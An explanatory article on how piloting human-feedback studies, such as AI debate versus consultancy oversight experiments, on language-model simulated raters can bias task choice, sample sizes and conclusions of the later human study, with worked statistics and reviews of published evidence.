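# How piloting human feedback studies on simulated raters can distort the final experiment

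## What does it mean to pilot a human feedback study on simulated raters?

A human feedback study is an experiment in which people rate, compare or check the outputs of an AI system, and their judgements are the data. Researchers usually test such a study on a few people before they pay for the full sample. Some now run a simulated pilot instead. They prompt or train a language model to answer as a human participant would, run the experiment on many of these simulated raters, and use the results to settle the design.

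Suppose a team wants to know whether debate helps non-experts judge AI answers. In the study, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a non-expert reads the exchange and picks one. A comparison group gets advice from only one AI. The team measures how often each group picks the correct answer. Before recruiting people, it runs the study on 200 simulated raters. Those who read a debate are correct ten percentage points more often than those advised by one AI. On a third of the questions, nearly every simulated rater is correct regardless of what it reads, and some of the written reasons suggest that the instructions lead raters to grade style instead of truth. The team uses these results to design the human study. It drops the easy questions, rewrites the instructions, and uses the ten-point difference to calculate how many people to recruit.

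Nobody appears to have directly tested how piloting on simulated raters affects a study's final result. Such a test would randomly assign some studies to be planned from simulated pilots and others from human pilots, then compare the results of the finished studies. The existing evidence is fragmentary, and most of it concerns how simulated answers differ from human ones.

### Why oversight research needs people

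Developers train AI models partly by rewarding them for outputs that people say they prefer, so mistakes in those preferences carry over into the training. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists the likely sources of systematic human error, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Systematic errors do not cancel out when more people answer. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples: an irrelevant extra option shifts people's preference between two others, an anchor skews their numerical estimates, and they stop searching once an answer seems good enough.

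The trouble gets worse when the AI knows more than the rater does. A person reading code may be unable to tell whether it will run. UK AISI uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. The term also covers proposed methods for letting people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided.

Debate is one such method. Two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, the usual word for a rater in these experiments. The standard comparison is consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single assigned answer, right or wrong. AI researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, and only the version with a judge is an oversight method.

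Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a study very close to the opening case. In it, 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease. Each judge answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one consultant, then answered again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The team also ran the task on language models that imitated such people, but to test them as possible overseers rather than to rehearse the human study.

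*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about letting models do all the judging. Across five experiments, 507 people made judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and consultancy did not help. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85 to 79, a fall just short of statistical significance. A team that had tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have given up on a method that works for people.

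These models were model judges, which gave their own judgments, whereas a simulated rater is meant to answer as some person would, errors included. So the result of Carro and colleagues shows only that a model's response to a debate is a poor guide to a person's unless something makes it more human. It does not show that a simulated pilot would have misled anyone. Results from model judges and people also sometimes agree. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) started with model judges and then checked whether the results held for people. Debate beat consultancy with both, and people were more accurate than the model judges under every protocol.

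### The jobs of a pilot

One purpose of a pilot is to find faults in the instructions and questions. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, describe a survey question about how far people trust scientists to provide accurate information. A scientist who answers it is rating a group they belong to, while someone who thinks science has become politicised is answering a question about politics. Both may tick the same point on the scale, so researchers can't detect the problem from the ratings alone. The traditional remedy is to have a few people think aloud while they answer, but such a small group can miss problems, especially when its members come from the same circles as the researchers and share their blind spots.

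A pilot also helps researchers choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Item difficulty is how often a given population of raters gets a task wrong, so a question can be hard for one group and trivial for another. Debate can't help if everyone already knows the answer, and if the material is too obscure, everyone guesses in both conditions. Published studies already use models for some of this selection. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen candidate claims against six criteria, such as whether the incorrect version sounded plausible, and then picked 121 by hand. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used six models as "simulated participants" to screen its manipulated debates before people judged them.

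The remaining job is to supply numbers for a power analysis, the calculation of how many people the study needs. One example will explain all the terms involved.

Suppose 70 per cent of judgements are correct after debate and 60 per cent after consultancy. The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between the two conditions, here ten percentage points. This is a realistic size. Rahman and colleagues found the same gap, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports 84 per cent for debate and 74 per cent for consultancy when humans argued.

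Now score each correct judgement 1 and each wrong one 0. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores scatter around their average; for these scores it is about 0.48. Divide the treatment effect by the standard deviation and you get the standardised effect:

0.10 / 0.48 ≈ 0.21

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In this example, with 100 people in each condition, one judgement per person and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the team has a little under a one in three chance of detecting a real ten-point benefit. Most researchers aim for 80 per cent power. A common rule of thumb for reaching it is to divide 16 by the square of the standardised effect, which gives about 360 people in each condition here. Because the effect is squared, one half as large needs four times as many people, so an error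 in the pilot's estimate of the effect leads to a proportionally larger error in the number of people the team budgets for.

People usually judge more than one item each, and some are better at the task than others. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the better half of the judges all reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on human debates. Ten judgements from one person therefore give the team less information than ten judgements from ten people. How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from stable differences between raters. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1 and everyone judges ten items, the team must multiply its 360 judgements per condition by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. It then needs about 68 people in each condition, instead of the 36 it would need if raters did not differ.

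The same statistic works for groups other than raters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies it to panels of copies of one model to measure how correlated the copies' errors are. On a test set for model judges, panels of Qwen3 models had error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. When one copy got an item wrong, the others nearly always did too, and asking more copies added very little information.

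### How to build a simulated rater

In the simplest method, a plain prompt, the researcher gives the model the instructions and materials that a participant would see and records the answer. To simulate 200 raters, the researcher repeats this 200 times. The "raters" then differ only because of the randomness in how the model picks its words.

To get more variety, researchers add a persona, a description of the person the model should play. A persona can be a single line or a whole biography. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to simulate research participants, gives the one-line example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". The tool that Hazra and colleagues built writes 50 biographies to fit the target population in the researcher's plan, without letting the planned questions influence them. One describes a 63-year-old tatami craftsman in Kurashiki who left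 school at fifteen. Researchers call a set of simulated participants that stands in for a human sample a silicon sample.

A persona that consists only of a demographic label can lead the model to give stereotyped responses. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving the model richer context, or asking it to act as an expert predicting how participants will respond rather than as a participant.

A digital twin models one real individual. The researcher fills the prompt with that person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts or other records. Park and colleagues, whose work Anthis and colleagues review, interviewed more than a thousand Americans and built a simulation of each from the transcript. This takes a lot of real people's time, so it loses some of the savings that make simulation attractive, unless the twins can be reused in many later studies.

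The last method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples, in this case records of what people did in experiments. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on data from 160 experiments. One argument for fine-tuning is that developers tune commercial models to be helpful assistants, which are more agreeable and more uniform than a group of people recruited online.

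### Replacing people, piloting, and combining the two

Simulated raters can serve different purposes, and arguments about whether they "work" often go wrong because people don't specify the purpose. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) classifies these purposes by what researchers do with the simulated answers.

Some researchers want to use models in place of human participants. They show that a model matches human answers in one setting, then use only the model in a related setting and treat its answers as findings about human behaviour. Hullman and colleagues reject this for research meant to confirm a hypothesis, because a model that matches people in the first setting may still be systematically biased in the second.

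Other researchers combine a small human sample with a large simulated one. They measure the model's errors where they have both kinds of answers, then use those errors to correct the final estimate. Prediction-powered inference is the best-known method for doing this. The published result then draws on simulated answers as well as human ones.

In piloting on simulated raters, a researcher tries out designs or hypotheses on the simulated raters, picks the promising ones, and tests those on people. Hullman and colleagues call this simulate-then-validate. The final analysis includes no simulated answers. The simulated data affect the result only through the choices they lead the researcher to make, and a reader of the finished paper may never learn about those choices.

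Most researchers who pilot a study on simulated raters use the answers to predict what the human study is likely to find. Hazra and colleagues instead read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, to check whether different personas understood the question differently. In their view, a question with four incompatible readings is defective no matter who produced the readings, so the personas need not be accurate. They add that if a question is misread in the pilot, the answers only predict the results of a misread question.

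### The case its advocates make

Anthis and colleagues hold that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, which they describe as preliminary runs that reveal possible problems and estimate effect sizes. They acknowledge that current simulations have flaws, but argue that in exploratory work, finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives, because a study on people comes afterwards.

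Simulated pilots can also save money and time. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an article for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists cheap pilots and sample-size estimates among the attractions of simulation. Luke Hewitt, who has tested GPT-4's predictions against the results of past experiments, told Miller that before a study on a topic such as trust in vaccines he would "definitely first simulate that experiment" and use the results to supplement his intuition. He thinks trust in the model matters less when the model only helps to choose conditions or question wording. In the same article, the sociologist David Broska insists that an experiment on human behaviour has to end in human data.

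Hullman and colleagues also argue that simulation can help researchers search through possible study designs. Suppose a researcher believes that mindfulness exercises lead students to study more. There are countless ways to design the exercise and measure the studying, and probably only a few would show the effect. Nobody can afford to try them all on people, and small human pilots are a poor way to choose among them, because with so few participants an apparent success is often noise. A researcher can use a model to try hundreds of versions, each with as many simulated participants as they like, though adding participants will not remove a bias in the model. Hullman and colleagues consider this less risky than replacing human participants but do not promise that it saves effort. In a May 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman had been fairly positive about one version of this approach, in which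 simulation helps a researcher think through the range of effects that different kinds of participants might show, which helps with sample-size calculations.

Most of these arguments come from social science at large, and some of them fit oversight research poorly. For example, other researchers have claimed that simulated respondents allow longer questionnaires because they do not tire. But UK AISI wants trials in which human auditors must catch a rare failure in a stream of AI activity that is nearly all fine, because people find it hard to stay attentive to such a stream. UK AISI could not use a pilot on raters that never tire to estimate how long a session its auditors can handle.

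## How can a pilot on models change what an experiment on people finds?

After a team pilots its study on a language model and fixes the design, every answer in the analysis comes from a person, and so does all the variation among the answers. The model's habits therefore cannot enter the final data and make people's answers as uniform as a model's.

The estimated treatment effect is safe too, because of random assignment. Suppose each judge has two possible scores on a question: Y(1) if they read a debate and Y(0) if they hear from a consultant. The team sees only one of the two for any judge. If it assigns judges to conditions at random, though, the two groups are alike on average, and so

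E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | debate] − E[Y | consultancy]

In a randomized experiment, the average treatment effect equals the difference between two group averages, which the team can measure. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) relies on this standard result, which holds regardless of what a model predicted beforehand.

The human study uses the design chosen in the pilot, and its estimate is unbiased only for that design, including its tasks and wording. A mistake in the pilot can leave the study with too little statistical power, change the question it answers, or lead the team to drop an effect without testing it on people.

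### The choices that carry over

A pilot that overstates an effect can lead researchers to recruit too few people for the final study. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* works through a case in which the true standardised effect is 0.5 but an earlier study put it at 1.34. A researcher who trusts the earlier figure and wants 80 per cent power recruits ten people per group, but the study's real power is 19 per cent. It will probably miss the effect. If it does reach significance, it will overstate the effect, because with ten people per group only an observed effect of about 0.94 or more, nearly twice the true one, is significant. A simulated pilot that exaggerated the benefit of debate would cause the same problems.

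The choice of tasks changes the question an experiment answers, because a treatment's effect can differ greatly from one task to the next. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a psychology experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if that person did wrong on purpose. The published paper reported one average across 20 pairs of short stories. When Simonsohn plotted the pairs separately, nearly half showed no effect. Dropping those pairs after a pilot would have made the reported average much larger, while dropping the others might have left no effect to report.

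Rewording a question after a pilot can also change what it measures. In an example from Hazra and colleagues, a survey question was how often people came across AI-made content online in the past 30 days. Personas who knew little about AI reasoned that they would be bad at spotting it and answered "rarely", while better-informed personas answered "often". The suggested revision was about content that people *believed* was made with AI. The revised question is clearer, but it measures perception, while the original was meant to measure exposure. Similarly, a team running a debate study might change "Which answer is correct?" to "Which answer did the debate support better?" because simulated raters found the second version easier to follow. The study would then measure persuasion instead of accuracy.

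Worse, exclusion rules can bias the estimate itself. Hullman and colleagues note proposals to try out attention checks on models before people see them. Simulated raters do not tire, so such a pilot may not reveal that many people will fail a check at the end of a long transcript. Suppose debate makes no difference to accuracy, and each condition has 50 careful judges, who are right 80 per cent of the time, and 50 careless ones, who are right half the time. Debate transcripts are longer than consultancy transcripts, so 40 of the careless judges fail the check after a debate and only ten fail it after consultancy. Excluding them undoes the balance that random assignment created, because it leaves a larger share of careful judges in the debate group. Accuracy is then 75 per cent for debate and 67 per cent for consultancy, and the team reports an eight-point benefit that does not exist.

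The comparison would still be fair if people failed the check equally often in both conditions and for the same reasons. But the study would lose statistical power, and its result would apply only to attentive judges, which is a considerable restriction for research on whether ordinary people can supervise AI.

Changing the outcome measure because of a pilot mostly affects the experiment's statistical power. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item workplace survey. The models' answers were too consistent with one another. Psychologists usually measure an attitude with several similar items and check that the answers agree, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that simulated answers overstate how well people's answers agree. After seeing such agreement in a pilot, a team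 might cut a five-item scale for trust in the AI down to two items. With people, two items would give a noisier score than the pilot suggested, which would make the standardised effect smaller.

A pilot can also lead a team to measure the wrong thing. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven pathways in which one attitude might influence another through a third. None showed up in the human data, but four were statistically significant in the simulated data. A team that planned its measures around one of those four would be asking people about a mechanism that appeared only in the models.

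A pilot on models does the most harm when it leads a team to abandon a hypothesis. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes an experiment on inferring people's writing style preferences, run on both people and GPT-4o. The model failed to reproduce human biases and introduced some of its own, so the two versions led to different findings. If a team had used the simulation to pilot a study of those human biases, it would have seen no sign of them and might have abandoned the study.

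A false negative in a simulated pilot goes uncorrected because the team never runs the human study, whereas a false positive usually gets corrected when the team tests the idea on people and finds nothing. Small effects are probably the most likely to be missed this way. Hullman and colleagues cite a project by Manning and colleagues that simulated social interactions such as bargaining and auctions, and estimated 12 causal effects. The simulations got the direction right for ten, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. The ten-point benefit of debate, at about 0.21 standard deviations, is small by the usual conventions.

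If many teams filter their ideas this way, a whole field could miss the same effects. Hullman and colleagues worry that researchers will increasingly choose questions that models handle well, such as how people react to a written message, over questions that involve tone of voice or messy real settings. They use Messeri and Crockett's term for the result, an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are searching the full range of hypotheses but are searching only part of it.

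### How good is the best of ten designs?

Some simple mathematics shows how much a team gains by choosing a design on simulated raters, and how far the pilot will flatter the winner. Suppose the team drafts *k* versions of its study. Let *H* be a version's usefulness with people, for instance how clearly it would reveal a real benefit of debate, and let *S* be its score in the simulated pilot. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. Then

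H = rS + √(1 − r²) · e

where *e* is the part of human usefulness that the simulation misses. It is independent of *S* and averages zero. The team picks the version with the highest *S*. Because *e* has nothing to do with *S*, it still averages zero for the winner, which leaves

expected H of the winner = r × (expected maximum of k standard normal draws)

The expected maximum of ten draws is 1.54. If *r* is 0.5, the winning version scores 1.54 on average with simulated raters and 0.77 with people.

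A version picked at random would average 0, so 0.77 is a real gain. Still, the simulated score is double what the team will get with people, and about one time in five the winner will be less useful to them than the average version. Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. If you pick an option because it scored highest, its score will on average overstate how well it does later. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the curse in experiments that compare several treatments. Here it affects the sample size if the team bases that on the winner's simulated result, but it does not affect the final estimate of the treatment effect, because the team collects fresh answers from people.

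Trying more versions produces a better winner, but the simulation also exaggerates its score by more. With 100 versions and the same correlation, the winner averages 2.51 in simulation and 1.25 with people. Improving the simulator's accuracy would be a better use of effort. If *r* were 0.8, the best of ten versions would average 1.23 with people.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used the same kind of model to study drug discovery, where companies screen huge numbers of molecules with cheap tests before trying a few on patients. They wanted to explain why the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 even though screening became far cheaper. In their model, when successful drugs are rare, raising the correlation between the test and the clinical outcome by 0.1 often helps more than screening ten times as many molecules. If the correlation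 is very low, extra screening achieves almost nothing. They suspect that the industry gained speed while its tests became less valid, though the model alone cannot prove this.

The same mathematics shows how often a team would abandon a good idea. Suppose an idea would score one standard deviation above average with people, and the team keeps only the top fifth of its ideas by simulated score. With a perfect simulator, the team would always keep this idea. If simulated and human scores have a correlation of 0.5, the team drops it about 65 per cent of the time.

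Nobody appears to have measured *r* for oversight experiments. Hullman and colleagues cite correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between simulated and human effect sizes in two large collections of social science studies, but the studies in each collection cover many unrelated topics. Ten versions of one debate study differ much less, so telling them apart is harder and *r* may well be lower. Hullman and colleagues similarly say that a simulated ranking gives coarser information than it seems to, and that only comparisons with human data can show how much coarser.

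A simulator's errors affect the ranking only if they differ between versions. If it doubled every effect, it would still rank the versions correctly, but a team that used the simulated effect sizes to set the sample size would recruit far too few people. Some researchers therefore propose using simulations to compare designs and ignoring the absolute size of the effects.

### What happens when a team drops tasks?

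Suppose a team has a large pool of candidate tasks for a debate study, and the benefit of debate to human raters averages ten percentage points across the pool, with a standard deviation of ten points between tasks. The team runs a pilot on simulated raters and keeps the half of the tasks with the larger simulated benefits. If the correlation between simulated and human benefits is 0.5, the human benefit on the remaining tasks averages about 14 points.

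The human study will then find an improvement of about 14 points, which is correct for the tasks it used. But the team would be wrong to say that debate improves people's judgement by 14 points on tasks of the kind it started with, because the true figure is ten. The selection also removes about 16 per cent of the variance between tasks, so debate looks more consistent than it is. Recruiting more judges would fix neither problem, because they would all judge the same tasks.

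Teams often select tasks by difficulty instead, as in the opening example, where the team dropped questions that nearly every simulated rater got right. The direction of the distortion is then harder to predict. If people struggle with some of those questions and debate helps them, the team will miss part of the benefit it was trying to measure.

Many analyses don't show this dependence on the choice of tasks. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, argues that the pictures or words in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Few researchers would trust a comparison between five very different people in one condition and five in another, yet many accept equally small sets of materials. When the paper's analysis allowed for random variation between materials, the standardised effects were much smaller than in the usual analysis.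 In a debate study, this kind of analysis would widen the margin of error to reflect how much the tasks differ. But it could only use the differences among tasks kept after the simulated pilot, so the margin would still be too narrow for the original pool.

Simonsohn disagrees that materials should represent a wider population. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis argue that researchers should choose materials to make sure that any effect arises for the hypothesised reason, and that five to ten well-chosen items are often enough. On this view, dropping tasks does no harm in itself, but choosing tasks for their large simulated effects could favour ones that show an effect for some other reason. In the experiment on secrets, the largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people revealed the secret to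 get the man help, not to punish wrongdoing. Selecting for large effects in a pilot could have kept that story and dropped sounder ones.

Which view is right depends on what the team wants to claim. A few carefully built tasks may be enough to show that judges benefit from seeing one AI rebut another. But if the claim is that debate would help people supervise AI at work, the tasks have to resemble that work, and filtering tasks with simulated raters makes it harder to know whether they do.

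### Don't human pilots have the same problem?

A sceptic could reply that pilots on people have the same problems. Any pilot can lead a team to choose the wrong tasks or recruit too few people, and human pilots are often tiny. *A tutorial on pilot studies* calls it dangerous to estimate treatment effects from pilots and says their main purpose is to test whether a study is feasible. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, which simulated thousands of small clinical pilots, recommends at least 70 participants just to estimate an outcome's standard deviation well.

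*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a pilot in which 35 people each answered five questions. The researchers knew this was too few people to show reliably how hard any single question was, so they relied mainly on the average across questions. For their power analysis, they assumed a treatment effect instead of taking one from the pilot, and they used the results to choose ten questions per person for the main study.

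In small human pilots, though, most of the error is random. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* found some bias in the estimates, but it was negligible next to the random variation, which shrinks as the pilot grows. Suppose that in the selection model a human pilot has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth purely because it is small. The correlation rises to 0.76 with four times as many people and to 0.92 with 16 times as many. The expected usefulness of the design that the pilot ranks best out of ten rises from 0.77 to 1.16 and then to 1.41. If a simulator's correlation is 0.5 because it misjudges how people respond to certain designs, it will stay at 0.5 however many simulated raters are added.

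Scannell and Bosley draw the same distinction between reliability and validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and a larger sample makes it more reliable. Its validity is how well it would rank the candidates with an unlimited sample. A large simulated pilot can be extremely reliable, which makes it easy to trust too much.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a formula for the number of simulated answers that would match a human sample. Ignoring the formula's other corrections, a model whose bias is half the size of the effect needs four times as many answers as a human study would, and if the bias is as large as the effect, no number is enough. The number of simulated answers that is useful therefore depends on how far the model's answers are from people's. *How Many Human Survey Respondents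 is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) offers a way to estimate that number from existing human answers.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked 16 models to predict how the public had answered 961 survey questions, then worked out how many randomly chosen people would have given an equally accurate estimate. The best model was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people. On a question that splits the public 60 to 40, a sample of that size is typically off by about ten percentage points. On 250 poll questions from after the models' training, the best model matched a sample of 49.

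Using several models barely helped. On the older surveys, all 16 together were only as informative as 25 people, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. So a team that repeats its pilot on a second model and gets the same result has learned little about whether people would produce that result too.

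These figures are for survey percentages, but a treatment effect is a difference between two conditions. If a model overestimates accuracy by ten points under both debate and consultancy, the errors cancel and the estimated effect is correct. If it overestimates accuracy by ten points only under debate, the estimated effect is off by ten points. A team can't tell from the survey results which of these to expect.

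Pilots on people have systematic errors too. In *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020) compared 39 pilots of childhood obesity programmes with the larger trials that followed. Many of the pilots had advantages that the trials lacked. They illustrate this with two successive trials of similar programmes. In the first, a specialist teacher gave 19 lessons over ten months, and in the second, ordinary class teachers gave six lessons over seven weeks. Across the 39 pairs, they linked four differences of this kind, including who delivered the programme and how long it lasted, to effect sizes that were 0.33 to 0.36 smaller in the larger trial. Adding more children to the pilots would not have removed these errors.

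However, a researcher can often foresee this kind of problem. A team that pilots a debate study on colleagues knows that they differ from the strangers it will recruit online, and it can pilot on some of those strangers instead. Guessing which tasks a model will misjudge is much harder. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which discusses companies that test product changes on simulated users, warns that a simulated test can pass its diagnostic checks and still lead to the wrong decision. A small human pilot gives some direct evidence about the new treatment.

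A simulation may still be the better guide for a team that can afford only a handful of pilot participants. A model that estimates a survey percentage as accurately as 23 people would is more accurate than a pilot with five people, but less accurate than one with 100. Adding people keeps improving the human pilot, while adding simulated raters barely improves the simulation.

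## Do simulated raters reproduce average human answers and treatment effects?

GPT-4 can predict the results of American survey experiments about as accurately as a pool of human forecasters. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 70 preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples, which had 119,330 participants and measured 469 treatment effects in total. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an American respondent, the message a real participant would have read, and the survey questions. They repeated this for many simulated respondents and used the difference between the average answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

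An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, so the predictions account for about 72 per cent of the variance in the actual effects. If the actual effects had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the predictions would typically miss by about 2.6 points even after the best possible rescaling, and some of that error would come from sampling error in the human results. Predictions this accurate are good enough to tell a ten-point benefit from no benefit.

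The rescaling matters because GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, and a correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the predictions. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study, says GPT-4's estimates were around twice the real effects.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried the harder task of predicting the results of megastudies, in which researchers test many treatments at once against the same outcome. This requires distinguishing between treatments with the same aim. Across 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower than in the main collection, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A team choosing between versions of a debate study faces a problem more like this one.

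Since people forecast about as well as the model, a team could ask its colleagues what they expect instead. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared the two on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, and the averaged forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87. Few teams can call on 119 experts, and averaging removes much of the error in individual guesses, so a simulation may help a small lab more than these similar correlations suggest. Bickley reports that in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

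Models do worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, than on main effects. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, the model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, and it distorted effect sizes. Many interesting questions about oversight are about interactions, such as whether debate helps novices more than experts, or whether it helps only when the judge starts out with the wrong answer.

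The 76 per cent also needs to be compared with the score of a simulator that always predicts the hypothesised effect. Journals mostly publish experiments that found the effect they were looking for, so such a simulator would score very well on published studies but be useless for deciding which hypotheses to drop. To judge a simulator for that job, researchers need to check what it predicts when people show no effect.

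### Why some simulations exaggerate effects and others shrink them

Simulated raters can also underestimate treatment effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* analyses thousands of A/B tests of news headlines from the website Upworthy. An A/B test is a randomised experiment in which a company shows different users different versions of something. The researchers had GPT-4o mini estimate how often an ordinary reader would click on each headline. The predicted differences between headlines recovered only 39 per cent of the human treatment effect.

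The difference between the two results may come from the tasks, though neither study varied the prompt alone to test this. GPT-4 answered as individual respondents who had just read a message, while GPT-4o mini predicted the average for a whole audience. A forecaster who can't tell which of two headlines will do better should predict about the same click rate for both, which makes the predicted differences too small. That reason doesn't apply to a model playing a respondent. Its prompt contains little besides the message and some questions on the same subject, so the message may influence its answers more than those of a real participant, who may skim the message or already hold a firm view.

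For yes-or-no outcomes, the size of an effect in percentage points also depends on the base rate. Suppose a reminder raises people's odds of doing something by a third. If 75 per cent would have done it anyway, the reminder raises the figure to 80 per cent, a gain of five points. If only 2 per cent would have, the gain is less than 0.7 of a point. A model could therefore predict the change in odds correctly but get the gain badly wrong because it started from the wrong base rate. In a debate study, a simulated judge that is right 95 per cent of the time before the debate can improve by at most five points.

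Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which inflates standardised effects even when the raw difference is correct.

So a team can't fix its simulated result with a standard correction. It might halve the effect because GPT-4 doubled effects in survey experiments. But if its own simulator understates effects as much as the one in the headline study, the corrected estimate will be a fifth of the true effect.

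A correction learned from past experiments can bring simulated treatment effects close to human ones. Spotify's researchers used some of the human results to learn how the model's predictions related to real clicks, then checked the corrected effects on other experiments. A linear correction missed the human effect by 3.8 standard errors, but more flexible machine learning methods came within sampling error of it.

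That works on a new experiment only under two assumptions: the model's output must capture everything about the treatment that affects how people respond, and the relationship between predictions and human behaviour must be the same as in the past experiments. Nobody can verify either assumption before people have tried the treatment. Spotify's researchers call the headline data a near-ideal case, because the treatments are short, similar pieces of text and there are thousands of earlier tests to learn from. Oversight research has far fewer experiments, and they differ in their tasks, judges and protocols.

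### What happened in two vaccination trials

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested whether a simulation could forecast the results of a particular experiment, which is what a researcher running a pilot needs. They used two completed field trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. In rural Ghana, whole villages received a health message, a low cash incentive, a high one, or none of these. In Sweden, individuals received a payment of 200 kronor or one of several other treatments, such as information. Both trials measured vaccination from administrative records rather than survey answers.

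A model predicted each participant's probability of vaccination from a description of the setting, the person and the treatment. The team split the units in each trial into three parts: a fifth for a pilot, a fifth as a small human sample to combine with the model's predictions, and three fifths held out to score the forecasts.

The team used two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3, all open-weight models, in four versions: as released, fine-tuned on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, fine-tuned on the trial's own pilot, and fine-tuned on the other studies and then the pilot. They used GPT-4o only as released. The table gives the effects of the three money treatments in percentage points, with the range across models.

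| Source of the estimate | Sweden, payment | Ghana, low cash | Ghana, high cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the held-out data | 4.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| People in the pilot | 2.6 | 22.4 | −6.9 |
| Models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | −39.2 to 11.2 | −36.1 to 9.5 |
| Models tuned on other studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | −14.8 to 11.3 |
| Models tuned on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | −5.4 to 3.4 |
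| Models tuned on other studies, then the pilot | 0.9 to 4.1 | 3.5 to 10.7 | −1.6 to 5.3 |

Without pilot data, the models could not reliably predict even how many people would get vaccinated. The open-weight models, as released, missed the vaccination rate by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana, and GPT-4o missed it by between 47 and 72 points in every Ghanaian condition. Tuning the open-weight models on other studies removed their largest errors, but it mostly pulled their predictions towards 30 per cent, the average rate in those studies.

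The same prompt produced both exaggerated and shrunken effects, depending on the model. The smaller OLMo 2 model predicted that about 2 per cent of Swedes would be vaccinated in every condition, so it predicted almost no treatment effect. Other models' predictions varied far too much with the description of the treatment. In three of the four models tuned on other studies, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the variation in predictions, compared with 0.2 per cent of the variation in what people did.

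Only the payment among the Swedish treatments had an effect distinguishable from zero in the held-out data. For a treatment built around arguments for vaccination, the human estimate was half a point, but Qwen3 8B predicted 43 points and the larger OLMo 2 model predicted 36. A team that used either model to choose which treatment to take forward would have chosen the arguments over the payment.

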